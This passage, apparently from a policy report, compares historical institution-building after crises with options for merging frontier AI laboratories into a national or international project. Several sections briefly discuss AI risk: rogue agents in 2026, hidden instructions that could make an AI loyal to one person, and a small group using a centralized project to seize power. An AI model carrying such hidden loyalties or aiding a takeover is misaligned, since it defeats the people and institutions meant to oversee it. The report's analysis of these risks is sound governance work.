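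Accounts differ on how much the hole contributed. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* quotes F. Sherwood Rowland, one of the two chemists, as saying that it "changed everything". But The Open University's *Working with our environment* points out that some negotiators claim it played little part, and that governments reached agreement before scientists had evidence that CFCs caused it. Diplomats had also signed a framework convention in March 1985, just before the discovery became public, so they already had a forum for negotiating limits. The hole probably hastened a process that was already under way, so the 28 months in the table are an uncertain measure of how fast a crisis can produce an institution.

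DuPont's statements at the time don't bear out the usual explanation for industry's support, given in The Option Space, that the company, which was the largest producer, already had profitable substitutes. Its scientists had identified several alternatives by 1980. But when DuPont endorsed an international limit in September 1986, it said that it would need roughly five years to bring alternatives to market in volume, and would do so only if regulation or the market gave it a reason to. When governments adopted the protocol a year later, a DuPont spokeswoman estimated five to seven years and denied that the treaty needed to impose cuts at all. The first of DuPont's new refrigerant blends went on sale in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*.

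*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives a more convincing reason for DuPont's change of position. CFCs had become a cheap, low-profit commodity, and US producers had lost about a fifth of the world market to the American aerosol ban while European firms kept selling. The substitutes were hard to make, so DuPont expected fewer competitors and better margins. But the substitutes would cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and customers would pay that only if governments restricted CFCs. Refrigerator makers could absorb the increase because coolant was a small part of their costs. DuPont therefore had a commercial reason to want an international limit years before it had many substitutes to sell.

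An AI company that a treaty chose to run the common facility might gain a great deal from a ban on its competitors, but the others would lose their main business and have no substitute product that a ban would make more valuable. The project's founders could try to let more companies benefit, for example by giving every large developer a share in the project, as Forethought's equity scheme might allow.

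The Montreal Protocol started out weak. The United States had asked for a 95 per cent reduction in CFCs by the end of the century and accepted 50 per cent. Developing countries got a ten-year exemption, and David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council estimated that the loopholes reduced the real cut to 35 per cent. The text allowed the parties to tighten the limits as evidence came in, and they eventually phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. This gradual approach worked because each cut in CFC production did some good. If an AI monopoly began by covering half of the frontier developers, the other half might race ahead.

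### Covid-19 and the dispute over sharing

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in early January 2020, which helped companies develop vaccines very quickly. Governments did not set up a body to negotiate a pandemic treaty until December 2021. After 13 formal rounds, negotiators finished a text on 16 April 2025, and the World Health Assembly approved it in May by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, as IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) reported. The United States did not take part.

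Negotiators reached the WHO Pandemic Agreement by postponing the hardest question, which is what countries that share samples and data on dangerous pathogens should receive in return. An annex is supposed to answer it, and no country can sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts that annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it can take effect. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), dated 13 November, gives May 2027 as the new target for the annex. If negotiators meet it, the first signature will come more than seven years after the COVID-19 outbreak began.

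Both sides of this dispute have reasonable worries. Lower-income countries shared what they knew during the pandemic, then waited for vaccines while rich countries bought several times what they needed. The lower-income countries want companies to sign a contract before using pathogen data, because a company that already has a product can refuse. Richer countries have agreed in principle that 20 per cent of the vaccines made in a pandemic should go to the WHO, but they object to conditions on the data, since researchers need to combine it freely with other databases. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that James Love of Knowledge Ecology International proposes attaching the conditions to the sale of finished products instead. Critics answer that this would give up the poorer countries' bargaining power at the one moment they have it.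 The United States is also trading health aid for pathogen data in deals with individual countries, and Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute fears that these deals will undermine the common system.

The WHO existed before the pandemic, had a legal staff and could convene almost every state, just as the IAEA could in 1986. The pandemic treaty also requires countries to give up little sovereignty, since its text denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates. Disputes over how to distribute benefits seem to have caused most of the recent delay, along with worse relations between the major powers. This is a bad sign for a broad AI treaty, under which countries would give up the chance to build frontier AI in exchange for access to somebody else's. Like the poorer countries now, they would have reason to demand firm guarantees first, and the benefits at stake would be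 larger.

Postponing a difficult question does not always cause this kind of delay. The IEA's members began work with their long-term programme unfinished, while the pandemic negotiators delayed the whole treaty over one unresolved part. Founders of an AI body who couldn't agree on sharing would do better to follow the IEA's example, though countries with little leverage might reasonably refuse to start without an agreement on sharing.

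### Shocks that produced little

The nine cases make crises look more productive than they are, because each was included for having produced an agreement. They show how fast governments acted when they did act, but estimating how often a crisis leads to an institution would also require the crises that led to little or nothing. Those are harder to find because few people write about them. The list is also biased towards fast responses. If an institution appears six months after a disaster, the connection is obvious, but if it appears fifteen years later, historians may well attribute it to something else.

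Nuclear accidents allow a small but useful comparison because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed when each one happened. On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. Foreign governments sent observers, read the American reports and improved their own training and emergency plans. The IAEA reviewed its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending review teams to plants whose governments invited them. No treaty followed, probably because the accident revealed faults in American regulation that Americans could correct.

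The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the highest rating on the international severity scale, the same as Chernobyl, but it produced only a non-binding action plan. One reason may be that the treaties on notification and assistance adopted after Chernobyl had already filled the most obvious gap. Of the three accidents, only Chernobyl produced binding treaties. Three cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they do show that having an expert agency in place does not guarantee binding treaties. Health crises have a similar record. The SARS outbreak of 2003 led to stronger reporting rules under existing regulations in 2005, and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 brought calls for better cooperation but no new binding agreement.

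A crisis that produces no treaty can still lead to institutions or methods that are useful later. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded an institute whose inspectors compared plants and put pressure on the weaker ones. Operators around the world copied the institute after Chernobyl. The rogue agents of summer 2026 might similarly lead AI companies to develop inspection methods that governments could adopt after a worse incident.

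A study of crises alone would also be biased in the other direction, because it would miss some of the ways institutions begin. Governments agreed on the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before any major disaster in either place.

### Depth against speed

The obligations in the table can be ranked by how much control a state gives up. States give up the least when they share information. Coordinating policy takes more, because a government has to change its own laws or spending. Inspection goes further by letting foreigners check whether the government has kept its commitments. States give up the most when they put an industry under common control, because they lose the power to run that part of their economy. An AI monopoly would require this last kind of obligation.

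No body that governments created after a shock reached this last level, whether it took them less than a year or longer. The Montreal Protocol came closest among the treaties that affect business, but it only capped what companies could produce. The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts exports of nuclear equipment through guidelines that each member applies itself.

Syria is the strongest evidence that intrusive measures can be carried out quickly. After a gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, the United States threatened air strikes. Within weeks it agreed on a plan with Russia, and the last of the chemicals that Syria had declared left the country in June 2014, ten months after the attack. Almost everything favoured speed, since the two great powers agreed, a treaty already banned the weapons, trained inspectors were available, and the target was a weak government in the middle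 of a civil war. Even so, Syria apparently kept or rebuilt part of its stock, because investigators blamed its government for a sarin attack in 2017.

An international AI monopoly would have to inspect the great powers, and nobody could threaten them as the United States threatened Syria. Its founders would also have to keep the laboratories running under new management, with staff willing to stay, whereas inspectors in Syria had to remove chemicals that nobody wanted to use for anything else.

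Depth doesn't fully explain speed. The Pandemic Agreement requires less of its members than the IEA treaty, yet its text took more than four times as long to be adopted. Agreements among a few states tended to be faster than agreements among all states, except where the Security Council could impose a decision. Nine cases are too few to separate these causes. Perhaps governments never attempted a rapid takeover of an industry because no crisis had made one seem necessary, and a sufficiently frightening AI disaster might.

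Ambitious institutions that were not responses to a single shock have also taken years to create. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it was established in July 1957. The European Coal and Steel Community took from May 1950 to July 1952. The United Nations charter took effect in October 1945, only four months after it was signed, but the founders had been planning the organization during the war.

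These precedents suggest that after a crisis, governments could require incident reporting within a year and perhaps agree on a common policy among allies, and that they could inspect chips if the United States and China both wanted it and trained inspectors existed. A common AI developer would probably take longer. If its founders moved as fast as those of the Coal and Steel Community, a halt to frontier training would have to hold for about two years before the shared laboratory could open. Meanwhile, governments would probably control the companies through their own laws, because a national government can seize or supervise a laboratory much faster than a group of countries can agree on who should own it.

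## Merging private laboratories into one supervised developer

Governments could agree to create a common AI developer, but they could not hand over the trained models, the engineers and most of the chips while these remained under the control of private companies that were not party to the agreement. Nearly every route to an international monopoly therefore includes a national step, in which each country gains enough control over its own laboratories to keep its international commitments. A new international laboratory could in theory skip this step by hiring its own staff and overtaking the existing companies, but governments would still have to restrain those companies while it caught up.

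How much control a government needs over a company depends on what the government has promised. If it has promised only that nobody will train larger models, the power to forbid such training is enough. If it has promised to contribute a model or a research team, it needs to own the company or have a contract with it.

### Six degrees of control

The table orders the possible arrangements from loose to tight and shows what each would mean in the United States, where most frontier developers are.

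| Arrangement | Legal power today | Staff | Weights and computing power | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and embedded inspectors | Export controls only; a licence needs a new law | Stay, with inspectors alongside | The company keeps both, but a regulator can block training or release | Keep their shares and bear the cost of delays |
| Shared safety body | Companies may share safety data; a joint slowdown risks antitrust suits | A few transfer to the body | The companies keep both and share test results | Hardly notice |
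| Contractor consortium under a state programme | Defense Production Act, to a disputed extent | Stay on company payrolls, with security clearances | The state owns the models it pays for and may reserve the largest clusters | Earn fees but lose the frontier as a private business |
| Chartered company | Companies can form one voluntarily; a monopoly needs an antitrust exemption | Move to the new company | The new company owns or leases both | Exchange old shares for new ones |
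| Forced merger | None; needs a new law | Move or resign | The merged company owns both | Receive shares at a ratio they may dispute in court |
| Nationalization | None in general; needs a new law and compensation | Join a state body or resign | The state owns both | Receive cash or bonds |

Dario Amodei's latest proposals for pacing AI, from 30 November, amount to a licence. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, Amodei wants Congress to consider mandatory audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used to help develop its successor, and a government power to block training. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that large laboratories can absorb the costs of such rules but small ones cannot. If he is right, a strict licence would by itself cause some consolidation.

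Antitrust law is an obstacle to a shared safety body because it forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) that a joint slowdown could count as such an agreement, and that the existing protection for cooperative research only partly covers it. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making such an agreement, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). By October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission compared the idea to digging a moat. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, current and former enforcers are generally content with existing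 law because companies may already share technical information about threats. But guidance on sharing threat data does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it, which a common developer would have to decide.

The strongest existing tool for a state programme is the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can direct the distribution of materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes how the act might produce a monopoly without any change of ownership. The government would reserve the largest data centres for its own project, leaving nobody else with enough computing power for a frontier training run. Whether the president could do this without Congress or the courts is contested.

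No American law lets the president order two healthy companies to merge. He could ask the antitrust agencies not to challenge a voluntary merger, but state governments and private plaintiffs could still sue, so a legally secure merger needs an act of Congress. Nationalization needs one too. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

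The constitution also requires fair payment for seized property, so seizing the laboratories would be very expensive. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, and Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* gives a figure near $2 trillion for Anthropic's planned share offering. Together they would cost about half of what the federal government spends in a year. A buyer would also take on Anthropic's computing contracts, which reportedly total at least $518 billion over the coming decade and are about 80 per cent non-cancellable. Google DeepMind would have to be separated from its parent company, Alphabet. Researchers at any of the laboratories could still resign after the purchase.

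Asked whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, a much smaller step than merging them, Trump said "I might" and pointed to Intel, where the government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9 per cent of the shares and got no seat on the board. A similar stake would give the state a share of the profits but no say over training.

### Radio in 1919 and atomic energy in 1946

American officials have twice consolidated a strategic technology under national control. When they did it through the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), they kept the technology privately owned and needed no new law. During the First World War the Navy ran the country's radio stations, and afterwards Congress refused to let it keep them. The largest commercial operator, American Marconi, was a subsidiary of a British company. That company was negotiating to buy the best long-distance transmitter from its American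 maker, General Electric. In April 1919 two naval officers asked General Electric not to sell.

General Electric instead bought out the British stake in American Marconi and founded RCA that October. American Marconi's other shareholders received RCA shares, and most of its managers and engineers kept their jobs. RCA's rules limited foreigners to 20 per cent of the voting stock, required American directors, and allowed a government representative to attend board meetings. Over the next two years, RCA and General Electric exchanged patent rights with AT&T and Westinghouse, which gave the group control of most of the patents needed to build a modern radio. In 1930 the Justice Department sued to break up the arrangement, and two years later General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their holdings.

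The operation took about six months, but it depended partly on luck. The British owner had little hope of running American stations against the Navy's wishes, and one company held the crucial transmitter. By contrast, several AI companies now have comparable models, and none has an obvious reason to sell. Officials also built RCA to keep foreigners out, and an AI company set up for the same purpose would have to rewrite its charter before other governments could share control.

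The Atomic Energy Commission came about in the opposite way, through a statute and the transfer of public property. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and at the end of the year five civilian commissioners took over the Manhattan Project from the Army. The commission acquired the laboratories and factories, about 4,000 civilian government employees and nearly 38,000 people who worked for contractors. The University of California kept running Los Alamos, and General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford, which DuPont had built for a fee of one dollar. Little changed for most workers, except that their employers' client was now the commission instead of the Army. The act made the government the sole owner of fissile material and of the plants that produced it.

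The US Atomic Energy Commission took over the nuclear weapons programme from the Army five months after the 1946 act that created it, though Congress had argued for most of the year before the act about who should be in charge. The handover was quick partly because the government had paid for nearly everything and had no shareholders to buy out. A government could do something similar with AI by commissioning and owning the next generation of models, while companies kept their existing ones. Because AI models become outdated so quickly, this might achieve most of what nationalization would for much less money. However, the companies would retain the know-how and could rebuild a rival project if the programme lost its funding. The commission's history also shows a danger of combining roles, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress split it up in 1974 largely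 for that reason.

### Whether there should be one Western project

Merging the laboratories might not make anyone safer. The most careful discussion, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* by Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, compares one project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would remove the race between Western companies, though teams inside one project can also race, and regulation could slow several companies down without a merger. Competition also gives companies a reason to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling all the chips might lengthen the American lead, which would make it easier to slow down at the dangerous moment. But China might merge its own laboratories in response, or try to obstruct the American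 project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Justifying the merger by the need to beat China would also make it politically harder for Washington to pause.

The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and closer help from government specialists, but it would be a more attractive target, and spies might attack it earlier. Davidson and Hadshar expect centralization to protect models better from criminals and minor states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

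Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. With no competitors, few outsiders would have the expertise to notice misconduct, such as hidden instructions that make an AI loyal to one person. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, which would leave everyone else with weaker tools. It would also grow closer to the government. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently. Designers could add checks and balances, but a project that no longer feared competition could abandon them. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralization is probably harmful on balance, but stress that nobody should be confident either way.

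Some of their reasons look weaker after 2026. They thought governments could regulate races between Western companies, but Ya Libnan reported that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend) below 10 per cent, and say that a higher estimate could reverse their conclusion. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. That figure may include other disasters, but someone who takes it seriously might accept more concentrated power to end the race.

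Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a supply-chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. A laboratory inside the government could hardly have refused. Altman endorsed Amodei's call within hours, which looks a little like the competition to appear responsible that Davidson and Hadshar describe.

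Their argument concerns a Western project, mostly under the American government. If several governments oversaw the monopoly, the others would have a strong interest in preventing an American coup. That might answer the objection if they controlled something the project needed, such as data centres on their own territory. If they held only votes, a host government determined to take over could ignore them.

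### Safeguards for a centralized project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development, but discusses how to limit the damage if it does. It proposes a team to work on international verification and six safeguards that depend on getting bad news to people with the power to stop the project.

Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. An emergency channel would work like CRITIC, the system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time for these warnings from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Either the technical staff or the leadership could trigger a pause. At fixed checkpoints, the project could continue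 only after making a case that the next step was safe.

A board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, would approve or reject new training runs and limit how far AI systems could take over the research. Internal auditors would examine how the project handles risk, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. A geopolitics division would plan responses to theft of the models, a foreign breakthrough or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

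These safeguards deal better with accidents than with Davidson and Hadshar's worry. A president who appointed the board and controlled the project's budget could weaken the board, and Congress would have to notice and object to prevent this. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, since only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it and Harry Truman was not told about it as vice president. Dissent channels and whistleblower protection would help, although nuclear-style secrecy makes whistleblowing harder. An independent source of information, perhaps inspectors from another country, would make the board's authority more credible.

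### Leaving the companies in place

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes developing AGI without a state takeover. One or more ordinary companies would build it under rules set by the host government, and anyone in the world could buy their shares. Bostrom is neutral between one company and several, and only the single-company version resembles a monopoly.

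In that version, a listed American company, "AGI Corp", would buy up its competitors with official encouragement and a promise from Washington not to enforce antitrust law. Foreign governments could hold shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. Some shares would carry more votes than others, and those shares might go only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Legal devices, public pledges and data centres in several countries would make it harder for any government to seize the company. Bostrom's main argument is that property law already exists and powerful people have an interest in defending it, whereas a new international organisation could take years to set up.

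He also argues that his model is fairer than an American national project, using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If a fraction *p* of people hold equal stakes and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a project that belonged equally to all of them would score 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The difference is small, and it is a poor guide to control, because a company's founders can keep the shares with the most votes. He accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less under the realistic alternatives.

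For an international monopoly, the larger problem is that the host government would still make the rules. Bostrom wants that government to give up some of its power to expropriate, but it could still restrict sales, so he expects that rivals such as China might continue their own projects. Other governments could vote their shares, regulate the products at home and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory, but this would be weaker oversight than a treaty would provide.

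### How close governments are

In June 2026, export controls made Anthropic disable its Mythos and Fable models within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and covered even the company's own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

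The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). By then it had let selected organisations use Mythos, and the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to approved partners. So the government can halt a product and choose its customers, but it gained no ownership and no say in the next training run. The order also weakened Bostrom's proposal, which relies on foreigners trusting the host country, because foreigners could have owned part of Anthropic that month and still been unable to use what it made.

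The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September uses no legal power. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of each company's board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, and leaves companies to develop standards in regular meetings. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line saying that it "may make sense" to put these steps into law later. In the table's terms, the accord is a loose shared safety body with some self-inspection, and each company remains independent.

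Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. It must report within 120 days, by the start of February 2027. Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), and his group is considering compulsory incident reports. He has cited the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, which supervise private firms without owning them, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force may well therefore recommend the loosest arrangement in the table. The Justice Department's separate task force seems mainly concerned with foreign interference and fraud, judging by Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*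 (2026).

There is little support for tighter control. Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization from the left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. The free-market R Street Institute rejects such demands in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central control.

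China would need fewer new laws. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public any generative AI that could shape opinion. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist intelligence work, and a 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian property once it declares a mobilisation. State investors also hold small "golden shares" in some technology companies, including one per cent of a main ByteDance subsidiary, which came with a board seat. In 2015 the government merged the country's two largest train makers, though it already owned both. DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance are private and compete hard, and Beijing may think this competition serves it well. It could probably merge their AI work much faster than Washington could merge OpenAI and Anthropic, but the founders and researchers might be less productive afterwards.

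### What a merger across borders lacks

No government has a law for combining its laboratories with another country's, and most of the relevant American laws would hinder such a merger. Under export rules, showing a controlled model to a foreign colleague in California can count as an export, so a joint laboratory would need an exemption for much of its staff. A federal committee can block foreign investors from acquiring control of a sensitive company, and the Defense Production Act does not apply to companies in Shanghai. A treaty would have to create an owner that neither country's courts or security agencies could seize, and each legislature would have to change its law to let models, chips and people move to that owner.

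The parties would also have to decide what each contribution is worth. An American company might bring a model valued in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while several leading Chinese companies publish their model weights for free and would mainly bring engineers, chips and a promise not to compete. No one could cleanly undo the merger, because a country that left could keep copies of the models and what its researchers had learned.

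If the United States merged its laboratories first, China also could not easily tell whether this was preparation for a joint body or the start of a national race, and it would be safer to assume a race. The two governments could reduce the risk of such a misreading by agreeing on international terms before either merged its laboratories, or by letting the other side's inspectors into the merged laboratory from its first day. Their September agreement on an incident channel and a dialogue provides for neither.

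## Opening a national project to other countries

A government could build a frontier AI project for its own purposes and later let other countries share control of it. The staff, chips and models would already be in place when the partners joined, so nobody would have to wait for a new laboratory. But the leading country would have to give up sole control of a project it already owned. The United States offered to give up sole control of the atomic bomb in 1946, but the plan was never adopted.

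### The steps, and where they tend to stop

One state first has to take the lead in AI. Its government merges or hires the country's AI laboratories and pays for training runs that nobody else can match. Governments usually start such projects because they fear a rival, as the United States feared Germany when it began the Manhattan Project. A legislature that has paid to beat a rival will be reluctant to share the result with that rival later. The project may never start if officials believe that private companies are keeping the country ahead.

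In this pathway, one country's project takes the lead in AI, and its government then offers other countries a share of control. It might do so because it expects its lead to be short, needs money or materials that others have, fears an arms race more than it values its advantage, or finds the advantage disappointing. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) relates that James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, took a hard line on the bomb until he realised that it wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviet Union. In late 1945 he accepted a plan for sharing it. Most governments never make such an offer because they think their lead will last. Many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would need many years to build a bomb because it lacked the industry and good uranium, but it tested one in August 1949.

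The parties next have to agree on the order of concessions. If inspections come first, the follower reveals its secrets while the leader keeps its weapon, but if the leader disarms first, it loses its protection before it knows whether the others are honest. Zaidi and Dafoe add that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may also show that side exactly what to attack. A staged plan could work if either side could stop at any stage without being worse off than at the start, which is easier to arrange between equals.

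Finally, the other countries must accept the terms and stop their own work. Real votes and a share of the benefits might persuade a country that is far behind, but one that expects to catch up soon has much less reason to stop on the leader's terms. A leader is most willing to share when its lead is short, which is also when other countries have less reason to accept.

### Britain's share in the bomb

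Britain started the first serious bomb programme, then ran short of resources and moved its scientists into the American project as junior partners. President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill set the terms in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it on a third country or pass information to one without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian agreed on the work programme and allocated scarce materials. Scientists working in the same field could share all their information, but sharing designs for large plants needed the committee's approval. Because the United States was paying far more, Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

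Britain therefore had a formal veto over the use of an American weapon. The two leaders agreed to this because they wanted the bomb quickly and thought it wasteful to build the same plants twice. Both reasons no longer applied once Japan surrendered. The agreement was also secret, and most members of Congress did not know it existed.

### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, to work out a policy for international control. Consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of its report and finished it in March. They assumed that inspectors could not reliably police national atomic programmes, so they proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the uranium mines and every plant that could serve a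 weapons programme. It would also do its own research on weapons. Governments could still run power stations, using uranium that the consultants wrongly thought could be made useless for bombs.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an international atomic authority that would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil. The United States would hand over information first, then plants, and finally its bombs. The report set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

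President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and changed it substantially. He added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to bar the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing punishments, and he put a survey of Soviet uranium first, before the United States had to reveal anything comparable. He let private companies keep much of the mining and refining, which weakened the authority's monopoly.

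Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, saw the problem with the order of disclosure. In his view, the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: the United States did not know how far its science had progressed or how much uranium it had. Under the plan it would reveal both, and Washington could then decide whether to continue with the plan. The public argument was mostly about the Security Council veto, which mattered much less. As Wallace and others pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries would be free to act against it, up to declaring war, whatever the voting rules were.

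Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and only then consider how to enforce the ban, according to the US Energy Department history *international control*. The veto would remain, and each state would punish violators under its own laws. Zaidi and Dafoe write that historians think Moscow made the proposal for propaganda and did not expect Washington to accept it.

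The UN Atomic Energy Commission, which had been debating the plans, approved a report based on Baruch's on 30 December. Ten members voted in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). Gromyko still objected that the control system lay outside the Security Council, that removing the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban on weapons should come first. The Soviet Union could block the report in the Security Council, so the vote in effect ended the attempt.

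### Whether the two sides could have agreed

In a 1996 essay that Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) reprints, the writer James Chace argues that the United States and the Soviet Union "might well have reached an agreement" if Washington had followed Acheson and Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war. Stimson had seen the bomb as a "master card" in post-war bargaining but changed his mind after Hiroshima. Chace blames the Cold War for undoing an approach that depended on cooperation between the superpowers.

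Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. Stalin had committed himself after August 1945 to building a bomb, did not seem to fear an arms race and refused to admit foreign inspectors. Washington valued the bomb as a defence against a larger Soviet army. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have helped, and that success would have needed something like Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength or much less conflict over Europe.

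The Soviet evidence mostly supports them. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Documents from Stalin's files, collected in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) blames both sides, because Stalin would not accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage, and Truman and Baruch would not compromise.

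But this evidence is mostly about 1946. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiations before anyone had used it, and Roosevelt came away suspecting that Bohr was a security risk. Nobody knows how Stalin would have answered, and since he was already receiving reports from spies, he might just have taken the information. Still, an offer made before Hiroshima would have reached him before he was fully committed to building his own bomb. A country leading in AI that waited to make an offer until it had shown its full strength could also find its rivals already committed to their own projects.

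### How American law closed the project to Britain

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), often called the McMahon Act, set up the US Atomic Energy Commission and cut off most nuclear cooperation with other countries. Truman signed it while the United Nations was still discussing the Baruch Plan. It barred the United States from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other nation until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also barred the government from giving fissile material to a foreign state. Anyone who passed on secret data intending to injure the United States could face execution. However, a later treaty, or an international agreement approved by Congress, would override the act.

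The trouble with Britain had begun before the act. In November 1945 Truman signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for "full and effective cooperation". Britain decided on its own atomic programme and asked for help with plutonium reactors. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum, reports that Truman replied that he had meant cooperation only in basic science. American officials also objected that a new arrangement with Britain might damage the talks at the United Nations, where the United States was offering to share with a rival.

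The United States reopened talks with Britain on nuclear cooperation in late 1947 because it wanted uranium. The two countries had been splitting new ore equally, which left Britain with far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 they replaced the Quebec Agreement with an arrangement that gave the United States most of the ore. Britain received information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed, and lost its veto over the use of the bomb. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952.

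Congress loosened the restrictions in 1951, but full cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Under 42 USC 2161, the United States still cannot exchange restricted atomic data with other countries, apart from listed exceptions, until effective safeguards exist. A secrecy law that Congress passed for a national AI project could last just as long, and would bind later presidents who wanted to share the project.

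### A space station, internet names and satellite navigation

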